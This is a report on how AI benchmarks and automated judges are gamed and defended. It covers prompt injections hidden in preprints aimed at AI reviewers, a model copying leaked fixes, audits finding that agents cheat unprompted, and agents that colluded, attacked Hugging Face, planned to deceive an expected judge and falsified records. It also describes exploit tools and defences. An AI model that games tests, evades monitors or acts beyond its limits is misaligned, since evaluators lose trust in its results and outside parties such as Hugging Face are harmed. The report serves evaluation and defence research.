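Researchers have also tried to influence AI systems that review scientific papers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported, in *"Positive review only"*, that it had found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review). The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Human readers would normally miss the text, but a language model given the file could read it. Some of the instructions were to write a positive review with no criticism.

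A co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the practice inappropriate and said that the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. Another author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended it as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. This defence is hard to reconcile with a request for praise, because an author who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have asked for a harmless phrase that would reveal the use of AI.

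The report showed that the instructions existed, but not that they changed any review. At the time, they could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to an AI system, which was often against the rules. When a conference provides official AI reviews, as AAAI did in 2026, authors can be more confident that an AI system will read their instructions, although people still made the decisions at AAAI.

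### Fixes copied from a repository's history

Fixed tests can also give misleading scores. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model changes the code to solve each problem, and tests check whether the change works.

IQuest-Coder is a family of open coding models from IQuestLab, which Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1* describes as the AI research division of Ubiquant, a Beijing hedge fund. IQuestLab first reported a score of 81.4%. Users then found that the model had sometimes copied the human developers' fixes from the software's later history, which was still in the test environment.

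IQuestLab responded by correcting the score to 76.2%, a drop of 26 problems out of 500. Most of the original score evidently didn't depend on the copying. The drop is only a rough measure of how much the copying helped, because some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

SWE-bench's maintainers called the leftover history a bug and have fixed it. The research group Epoch AI describes its own runs in *SWE-bench Verified*. It deletes everything recorded after a problem was reported and gives models no network access. There is no evidence that IQuestLab told its model to copy, or knew the model was copying when the lab published the first score. The model seems to have found the shortcut on its own.

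### How often agents cheat unprompted

Other models take similar shortcuts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models from seven developers by the security company Dreadnode. Each model attempted each of 23 tasks under three different prompts, which produced 1,518 records in total. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every record for cheating, a program looked for signs of cheating that Claude had missed, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

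Under the neutral prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. All but one model cheated, most often by searching the web for a published solution or looking for the flag in the files that ran the test.

The agents had a search tool, and the neutral prompt did not forbid web searches. Looking up a solution therefore broke no instruction, although it defeated the purpose of the test. A model that looked up a solution might have solved the task without help, so the gap of about 15 percentage points is an upper limit on how much cheating raised the average score.

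The strictest prompt gives better evidence of rule-breaking because it listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The share of attempts that involved cheating, including failed ones, fell from 33.0% under the neutral prompt to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and an anti-cheating prompt increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

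Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a check by the US standards institute NIST that found it in 0.3% of records, and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful records. Differences in models, tools and definitions probably explain part of the gap, since Dreadnode also counted failed attempts and gave its agents web access.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained a similar result in its own security tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. An automated monitor identified the attempts and may have missed some. Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI also reviews records by hand before publishing scores and says that,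 to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

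| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. Faisal's interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

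Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than manipulating a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This would be harmful even if nobody were grading the agent.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Before publishing its story on the results, the news site TechCrunch asked several of the developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for comment. A Ukrainian version of that story, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), includes no replies.

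### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit known software flaws. As in Cybench, agents show that they have succeeded by submitting a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found a way to exchange messages, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

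OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

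The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand the benchmark's scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a language model to examine their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this judge and hoped material on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked.

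As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not running such a judge, so the flags alone would have passed. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way around the check they expected, and there is no sign that the incident inflated a published score. But it did affect the records that investigators rely on, since at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 that METR examined contained falsified entries. The falsified entries METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

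OpenAI describes a slightly different motive in its technical report, where it says agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. METR considers this motive less important, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The two explanations may apply to different agents or stages of the incident, since OpenAI also reports that agents were asking for public material about its tests as early as 8 July.

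OpenAI says the actions were unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tasks. It attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The company accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. On 27 June, for example, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents later gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

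METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted every removal that was important to the conclusions.

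A later study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), may help explain why so many agents joined in. It tested about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. In a separate experiment with agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Evaluators who let agents see each other's work may therefore need to remove rejected cheats as well as accepted ones.

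### Did any real case start from a better way of judging?

None of the cases above clearly depended on a method for making automated judges more accurate. The private testing on Chatbot Arena relied on repeated attempts, and IQuest-Coder copied answers that should not have been available to it. The null model and the hidden instructions were aimed at automated judges, but they exploited the judges' tendency to follow instructions in the text they were assessing.

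In 2024, before Meta tuned its experimental version of Llama 4, LMSYS published estimates of how length and formatting affect Chatbot Arena votes. Meta could have used these estimates, but there is no evidence that it did, and it could have learned what voters liked from its own private tests.

The Hugging Face incident is closer in one respect. Having a model check how an agent obtained its flag makes judging more accurate, and the agents knew about this check from a published paper and planned with it in mind. But they saw it as an obstacle to get around and did not use it to raise scores.

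The best candidate for a documented case is a TREC search competition entry that was built with a publicly known automatic judge and ranked far higher in the automatic evaluation than in the human one. This happened in a real competition, so the link between improving judges and manipulating their scores is not purely hypothetical. However, it is a single case from a research competition, and the entry reused a complete judge rather than a method for improving one.

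For most methods that improve automated judges, the evidence of manipulation comes only from experiments. Yang and colleagues raised scores with a list of known biases, and Ding and colleagues shifted a judge's preferences by refining its rubric. There is even less evidence for reversing an honesty vector from JUSSA, which Eshuijs and colleagues only mentioned as a risk.

People or agents might have used methods for improving judges to manipulate scores without anyone noticing. An answer tuned to a judge's known preferences looks like an ordinary answer, and most developers don't disclose their training data. But the documented cases suggest that people and agents have had little need for such methods, because publishing the best of several scores or copying an existing solution is much easier.

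## Checks built into the evaluation pipeline

Evaluators could have prevented several of the documented cases before running any models. IQuest-Coder copied fixes that were still in the test environment, and the null model won because judges read its text as part of their instructions. Evaluators can look for such flaws before release, test doubtful answers during judging, and limit how much submitters learn from their scores afterwards.

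### Auditing a benchmark before release

In an adversarial audit, somebody tries to get a high score without doing the tasks, and the evaluator fixes the flaws that allowed it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed past cases of reward hacking in agent benchmarks, where a model uses tools to complete a task, and grouped the flaws behind them into eight classes. Examples include answers the agent can access, scoring rules that accept loosely matching text, and judges that treat submitted text as instructions.

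The researchers turned these classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. One of the easiest tests is to run an agent that returns empty answers, since any task on which it scores above zero has a flaw. Another item covers whether crashed tasks are silently left out of the total. Five items concern automated judges. Under these, evaluators should mark clearly where submitted text begins and ends, remove anything in it that looks like an instruction, and make the judge reply in a fixed format. They should also have the judge assess specific claims or actions instead of an agent's whole record, and use fixed rules to check its verdicts where possible.

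Checking every benchmark against the list by hand is slow, so the researchers automated the process in a tool called BenchJack, released in May 2026. A coding agent reads the benchmark's code, traces where the tested model's output reaches the scorer, and searches for the eight classes of flaw. It then builds an exploit, a way to score highly without doing the tasks. Running the exploit shows whether the flaw is real.

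BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. BenchJack had read the scoring code, which a model under test might not see, but its exploits could use only information and actions available to such a model. The results therefore show that these exploits are possible but don't measure how often models use them. Flaws in automated judges were among the less severe, while the most damaging flaws let the agent interfere with the scoring software or its results.

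The researchers also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost always failed, but when BenchJack attacked again, the number of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Some of the others ran the agent and the scorer in the same process, which takes a redesign to fix. On the four where the first repairs had worked best (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of hackable tasks from near 100% to under 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, although this only means BenchJack could no longer find an exploit.

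### Repairs that reject honest work

A repaired test can be so strict that it fails honest solutions. To prevent this, Zhong, Segal and colleagues gave three models different jobs in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). A "hacker" tries to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" repairs the test, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. The system keeps a repair only if the solver still passes.

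The researchers first had three leading models look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the scoring code. The models found at least one in 323 tasks (16%). The researchers then applied their method to 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the result:

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | Before repair | After repair |
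|---|---|---|
| Its own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks based on hints from people | 50% | 39% |
| Honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The repairs stopped more than half of the attacks the model devised but far fewer of those people devised. They also lowered honest solvers' scores by 11 percentage points. In one task, the new test compared solutions with a reference so closely that it rejected a legitimate alternative method.

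On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, the researchers saved time by using a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. The final repairs blocked every attack, but also every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. After a model relaxed two of the repairs, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's passed, and the attacks still failed. If the researchers had measured only attacks, they would have missed that the repairs had made the benchmark useless. BenchJack's main results could hide the same problem, because they report the share of hackable tasks but not how many honest solutions still pass.

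### What automated audits miss

Audits can also look for accidental faults, such as unclear instructions and wrong reference answers. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI auditor examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. About half of the problems in safety benchmarks concerned the evaluation itself, including unreliable automated judges.

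The auditor makes mistakes too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs for 21 problems, and the auditor found 14 of those problems. When people reviewed 11 of its findings on other tasks, they fully confirmed eight. This was an easier test than the main audit because the auditor could read records of past runs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar tool, BenchGuard, that passes its findings to experts for a decision.

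Experts should make that decision partly because removing faulty tasks changes the results. In the larger audit, removing them raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by almost 10% and changed the models' ranking. A developer who could choose which tasks to call faulty might use this to raise its own score, though the researchers did not test this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants leaderboards to publish their audit results and a second score for any subset that leaves out faulty tasks. If the original score stays visible, readers can see how much removing those tasks changed it.

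### BenchJack's own dual use

BenchJack is an unusually direct case of dual use because its exploits work as they are, whereas someone with a list of a judge's biases still has to write answers that exploit them. An evaluator can rerun BenchJack's exploits after each repair, but a dishonest developer could use them to inflate a score on any unrepaired benchmark. The researchers have released the tool, so anyone can also run it on new benchmarks.

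Models might use this material without a developer's help. In the Hugging Face incident, agents planned around a check they had read about in the ExploitGym paper. An agent with web access might also look for a published exploit, though this has not been documented.

Zhong and colleagues, who also released exploits, consider the added risk low because they used only public models and gave attackers little new ability. This is reasonable, since anyone could ask the same models to attack a benchmark. But a finished exploit still reduces the time and skill needed to cheat, and it is most useful between its release and the repair of the flaw it exploits.

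### Judging an answer against a false reference

Some submitted text wins approval whatever the correct answer is. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, call this a blind attack and define it by an equation:

P(accept | q, x, a₁) = P(accept | q, x, a₂)

q is the question, x is the submitted text, and a₁ and a₂ are any two reference answers. The equation means that changing the reference does not change the judge's chance of accepting the text.

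Counterfactual evaluation tests whether a submission passes regardless of the reference answer. The judge first compares the submission with the true reference. If the judge accepts it, the evaluator replaces the reference with an unrelated false one and runs the judge again. A correct answer should now fail, so the evaluator flags any submission that passes both times.

For example, suppose the question is which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics, and the false reference is "Penguin":

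| Submission | True reference (Salt Lake City) | False reference (Penguin) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They were held in Salt Lake City." | Accepted | Rejected | Correct |
| "Denver" | Rejected | Not needed | Wrong |
| The question in slightly different words | Accepted | Accepted | Flagged as an attack |

The researchers tested the method on 600 questions from six datasets, with a correct answer, a wrong answer and a reworded question for each. The table shows how many of the 600 attacks and 600 correct answers each judge accepted, with and without the second check.

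| Judge | Attacks accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 → 1 | 591 → 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 → 2 | 587 → 568 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 → 1 | 586 → 571 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 481 → 15 | 585 → 555 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 → 127 | 541 → 524 |
| Mistral-7B | 466 → 265 | 534 → 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 523 → 33 | 536 → 121 |

With the three strongest judges, the check stopped almost every attack and wrongly flagged few correct answers. Before the check was added, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 95.8% of the time. GPT-4o then detected them with an F1 score of 0.958, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The method only works if the judge can follow an instruction to treat a false answer as true. Llama-3.1-8B often couldn't, and flagged most correct answers as attacks.

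The prompts make these results look better than they are. The first prompt instructed the judge to accept anything that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question arguably does. The second explicitly instructed it to accept paraphrases of the question, so it worked partly as a detector for this attack. A clearer first prompt might have stopped many of the attacks on its own, and the experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

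Unreliable attacks are also harder to detect. Suppose a text has a probability p of passing each time, whatever the reference, and that the two verdicts are independent. It passes the first check and escapes the second with probability

p × (1 − p)

An attack that works 95% of the time then gets through about 5% of the time, but one that works half the time gets through 25%. Liu, Kondo and colleagues suggest using several false references and combining the results. If the evaluator flags any answer that passes with any of three false references, the second attack gets through about 6% of the time, but the evaluator will probably also flag a larger number of honest answers.

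The method requires one extra judge call for each answer that passes the first check, and someone has to produce the false references. It can't be used for essays or other tasks without a reference answer.

### Seven defences against attacks in the answer

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, used a test framework called RobustJudge to compare seven more general defences. They tested the defences against 15 attacks on translation tasks, with 30 cases per attack. The main judge was Openchat-3.5, a small open model. An attack counted as successful if it raised the judge's score by more than it raised the measured quality of the text.

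Four of the defences change what the judge reads, and three try to detect attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenisation | Breaks the text into different tokens | 16.7% | – |
| Delimiters | Mark where the answer begins and ends | 60.7% | – |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the answer | 63.3% | – |
| Extra instructions | Warn the judge about manipulation | 61.3% | – |
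| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | – | 48.4% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Does the same for one passage at a time | – | 51.2% |
| LLM detector | Asks a model to look for an attack | – | 65.7% |

About 60% of the attacks succeeded with no defence, and delimiters, sandwiching and extra instructions made no useful difference on average. Delimiters are also on BenchJack's checklist. They may work better with newer judges, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that they are enough.

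Retokenisation did best, but it failed completely against an attack that combined several techniques and stopped only 10% of cases of another attack. It also ranks first only after the correction for text quality. Before that correction, the attacked answers' scores rose by 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, under retokenisation and fell by 0.20 to 0.25 under the other three methods. Retokenisation can also make a judge less accurate on unattacked answers, because it changes how the judge processes them.

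Half of the answers in the detection tests were honest, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the two perplexity filters did no better. The LLM detector caught 65% of attacks, but the published figures imply that it also flagged a third of honest answers. If one answer in a hundred contained an attack, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would contain one, and people would have to review about a third of all answers to find them.

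The wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. The researchers split prompts into six parts, such as the judge's role and the criteria, and improved one part at a time. Across four judges and three attacks, about 7% of attacks succeeded against the resulting prompt, compared with 19% to 25% against three common prompts. Two of the common prompts did slightly better on Openchat-3.5, the judge used for the tuning, so an evaluator should test a prompt on the judge they will use.

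Alibaba's commercial judge, PAI-Judge, resisted nearly all the attacks that researchers tried individually, but a combination of two techniques succeeded. The researchers reported this to Alibaba. Evaluators should also test defences against combined attacks.

### When the language changes

A defence that works in English may fail in another language. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted text in eight languages into passages and measured how often each of two open models rated a passage as more relevant to a search query than people had.

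Without inserted text, the rate was 22% for GPT-OSS-20B and 26% for Qwen3-32B. Inserted instructions in English raised GPT-OSS's rate to 69% and Russian ones raised it to 38%, while Swahili ones did not raise it. Russian instructions raised Qwen's rate more (to 62%) than English ones did (to 54%), which testing in English alone would not have revealed.

The simplest defence is a filter that looks for suspicious words, but it works only in languages whose words are on its list. Vo and colleagues argue that covering every language is impractical, though they don't report how often such filters fail. They tested PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove inserted text. It brought error rates for inserted instructions close to normal in all eight languages tested.

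PromptArmor was less effective against inserted text that contained no instructions. In its usual form, it mostly missed phrases copied from the search query. A modified version removed nearly all of these, but still missed some reworded queries and irrelevant passages. With irrelevant passages, Qwen's error rate was 28% to 35% and was highest for English, so the type of text mattered more than the language. PromptArmor also sometimes deleted legitimate content.

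Judges can be less reliable in some languages even without an attack. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a judge's labels differed from human labels by more than 5% in six of ten languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers validate a judge separately in each language and state where they haven't.

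*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) recommends five checks that cost little compared with human labelling. The evaluator swaps the order of the answers, translates or paraphrases them to see whether the verdict changes, and gives the judge equivalent answers to see whether it declares a tie. The evaluator also checks the quality of the translations and reports results for each subset with a margin of error.

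### The Ladder rule

Scores themselves can help submitters cheat. A developer who submits many versions and sees an exact score for each can keep changes that happen to suit the test questions, even if they make the system no better. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed limiting this feedback. Their rule publishes a new score only if it beats the submitter's previous best by a set margin. They wrote it for error rates, where lower is better, but for scores it becomes:

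- If S > R + η, publish S, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, publish R again.

S is the new measured score, R is the last published score and η is the margin. Suppose η is one percentage point, and a developer makes six submissions:

| Submission | Measured score | Score to beat | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | – | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 71 | 71 |
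| 4 | 70.6 | 72 | 71 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 72 | 71 |
| 6 | 73.6 | 72 | 74 |

The fifth submission scored 1.3 points higher than the fourth, but the leaderboard shows 71 for both, so the developer can't see the difference. The developer therefore can't use small, lucky gains to guide later submissions.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the gap between the published score and the true score of the best submission so far is at most on the order of

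(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. The bound holds however the developer uses earlier scores. With 1,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises it by only about 12%. On an ordinary leaderboard with precise scores, the worst error can grow with the square root of k, or tenfold in this example.

The guarantee is weak for a benchmark of typical size. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the full formula allows an error of about 33 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. So the guarantee shows that extra submissions add little error, but not that any particular score is accurate.

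Experiments give better evidence of the rule's practical value. Blum and Hardt simulated an attacker who submitted random guesses to a leaderboard backed by 4,000 labels and used the published scores to combine the guesses. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attacker's score soon looked much better than chance, although the attacker did no better than chance on other data. With the Ladder, the error stayed within the range that luck alone would explain.

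One version of the rule sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two submissions differ in correctness on 100 of 1,000 questions, for example, the margin is about one point. Applying this version to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, hardly changed the rankings, so the rule did little harm where there had been little overfitting to correct. However, the rule also keeps honest developers from learning about small improvements.

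Submitters can weaken the rule by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with 27 private versions of a model would have a similar advantage if the leaderboard treated each as a separate competitor. Submitters with a private copy of the judge can also get feedback that the leaderboard can't limit.

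The Ladder can't correct a bad judge either. The "true score" in the proof is the score a system would get on unlimited similar questions scored the same way. If the judge rewards long answers, the Ladder will accurately report the inflated scores of systems that write them. Hardt, who has since written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

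### Human spot checks

In a spot check, people grade a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator can then estimate the gap between the judge's score and the true score, and subtract it from the judge's score. Suppose a judge passes 640 of 1,000 answers, for a score of 64%. People check 100 of the 1,000 at random and find that the judge wrongly accepted four and wrongly rejected none. The estimated gap is four percentage points, so the corrected score is 60%.

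The margin of error is about four points either way. That is small enough to detect the inflation in Zhou's self-play experiments, where the gap exceeded 70 points, but too large to distinguish two models whose scores differ by one point. On a much larger benchmark, reducing the margin to one point would take almost 1,500 checks.

The sample should also include enough answers from each system. One hundred checks spread evenly over 40 systems cover only two or three answers from each, so a single cheat could easily escape notice. An evaluator with little money could concentrate extra checks on systems near the top of the leaderboard and on those whose scores have risen suddenly. These checks should stay separate from the random sample, or the estimate of the gap will be biased.

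People can also check the cases that an automated tool flags. Zhong and colleagues reviewed the first 49 task environments in which a language model had identified cheating and found no false alarms. Such a review doesn't cover cheating that the tool missed, so people still need to check a random sample.

Human checks are weakest where the correct verdict is uncertain. Annotators often disagreed about which answers in the JUSSA experiments were manipulative, and human readers preferred rubrics edited to shift a judge's verdicts. Experts can also struggle to check an advanced proof or a long program in a reasonable time.

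### Separating those who build, judge and submit

None of these checks stops someone who controls the whole evaluation. Zhong and colleagues point out that a developer who runs the testing software can get around any fix to the tests, for instance by giving the model the answers. The evaluator should therefore run the tests rather than the developer, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified.

Whoever edits the rubric should not see how each edit affects particular models. The evaluator should choose the automated judge and any comparison answers before seeing results. People doing spot checks should not know which system wrote an answer. Developers can still suggest corrections, but someone without a stake in the ranking should decide whether to accept them.

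Full separation is expensive because the evaluator has to pay for computing and staff. It is also difficult when the companies that supply the best judges have their own models on the leaderboard. Using judges from several companies only partly solves this problem.

An evaluator who tests a closed model also has to trust the developer to provide the version the public will use. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick shows why this matters. The evidence for separating roles comes from cases like this one, not from experiments that measure how much manipulation the separation prevents.

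### Matching safeguards to manipulation

| Safeguard | Manipulation it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial audit and repair | Agents that score without doing the task | Misses unknown flaws and may reject honest solutions |
| Counterfactual evaluation | Text that the judge accepts whatever the reference | Needs a reference answer and a capable judge |
| Retokenisation and LLM filters | Instructions and other inserted text that sway the judge | Combined attacks and text without instructions can get through |
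| Tests in every language used | Attacks that work better in some languages | Needs reliable labels or translations in each language |
| Ladder rule | Repeated submissions tuned to published scores | Multiple accounts and private copies of the judge |
| Human spot checks | Inflated verdicts of any kind that people can recognise | Small samples and disagreement between people |
| Separation of roles | Slanted rubrics, favourable choices of judge and leaked answers | Cost, and judges from competing companies |
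| Commit-first judging | Persuasive wrong answers | Problems that the judge can't solve |
| Held-out checks | Gains in score without gains in quality | Tasks where correctness is hard to establish |
| Judge panels | Answers tuned to one judge | Mistakes that the judges share |
| Style control | Extra length and formatting | Features that it doesn't measure |

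## What to publish about judges, their flaws and their scores

Evaluators have to decide how much to disclose about any safeguards they use. A full description of a judge lets readers check its scores, but it also shows submitters what the judge rewards. Researchers who find flaws in judges face the same choice.

### What researchers warned about and what they released

In their ethics statement, Lai and colleagues warn that people could use bias detection to carry out targeted attacks or get around safety measures. They oppose such misuse and call for stronger ethical guidelines. In the next paragraph they offer readers the complete code and mention no limits on who may use it.

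Eshuijs and colleagues worry about their dataset as well as reversed honesty vectors, because some of its prompts instruct a model to manipulate people. They judged the release "net-positive" because the manipulation is subtle and comes from small open models, and because the dataset lets researchers measure behaviour that would otherwise go unexamined. However, the subtlety varies by model. In their early tests, a Llama chat model flattered users much more than Gemma did.

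In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 3,808 tasks in which an AI agent has to call software tools correctly and in the right order. They warn that people could use their analysis of the judges' failures to game similar judges. In response, they released all their prompts, scoring code and raw outputs so that others could develop countermeasures.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that read a safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then label the actions safe or unsafe. Some verdicts changed when they reworded the policy without changing its meaning. The researchers acknowledge that people could use this to game safety verdicts, and say they reduce the risk by reporting only aggregate patterns of failure. But their repository contains the reworded policies, the identity of each test case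 and every raw response from the judges. An appendix describes individual cases and the wording changes that flipped their verdicts.

All four teams released their methods, so the risks they named seem to have had little effect on what they published. Conferences may encourage release. In the checklist that Weng and colleagues filled in, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference suggests gated release as one way to limit misuse. It also warns authors that reviewers will think less of a paper whose results others can't reproduce.

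### What other people can do with the details

Published details let others check a result. Anyone can recalculate Weng and colleagues' figures from the stored responses without paying for new calls to the judges. The stored responses matter because a judge that runs on a supplier's servers can change. When the researchers repeated their tests later, their reliability score for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.28 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that suppliers may have updated their models between the tests.

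OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, is harder to check. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't easily confirm the figure or remove the broken tasks from their own tests.

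Publishing details about a judge also helps people repair it. The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* were prompted to give full marks by default when they had no reference answer. Verma and colleagues tried a default of half marks on the hardest tasks. Agreement with the correct scores rose by 4.1 and 5.6 percentage points for the two weakest models being judged, and by at most 1 point for the other three. Anyone who can read the prompt can make the same repair, but a submitter can also learn from it that doubtful answers will get full marks by default.

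Openness can also make competition fairer. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some companies knew they could test several models privately on Chatbot Arena. A company whose model serves as a benchmark's judge also has an advantage, because it can study that model freely even if the evaluator keeps the prompt secret.

### How far secrecy protects a judge

The main argument for withholding details is that a known judge is easier to manipulate, and some evidence supports this. The agents in the Hugging Face incident planned around a check they had read about, and the inflated TREC entry relied on a publicly known judge. BITE's style edits also worked almost as well when the program chose them at random from a list of published biases.

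But attackers can manipulate a judge's scores without access to its prompt or weights. Li and colleagues, who developed RobustJudge, demonstrated this on PAI-Judge, Alibaba's commercial service. The service shows users only scores from 0 to 10, one overall and one each for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness. Attacks the researchers had prepared elsewhere hardly changed the scores of the flawed answer they examined. They then had a small open model revise the answer repeatedly, keeping its errors and using only the returned scores as a guide. Combined with a second technique, this raised the answer's rating.

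This is only one example, but it suggests that secrecy can stop ready-made attacks and still fail against someone who can query the judge repeatedly. Yang and colleagues' BITE needed only 25 rounds of feedback per question. Limiting feedback therefore probably protects a judge more than hiding its prompt does. An attacker also learns more from six separate scores than from a single verdict, although honest developers find the separate scores useful too.

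Evaluators can also keep secret which model is judging, but this does little to stop attackers from exploiting preferences that many judges share. The biases that Lai and colleagues found in a small open model also misled GPT-4o, so an attacker doesn't have to practise on the real judge.

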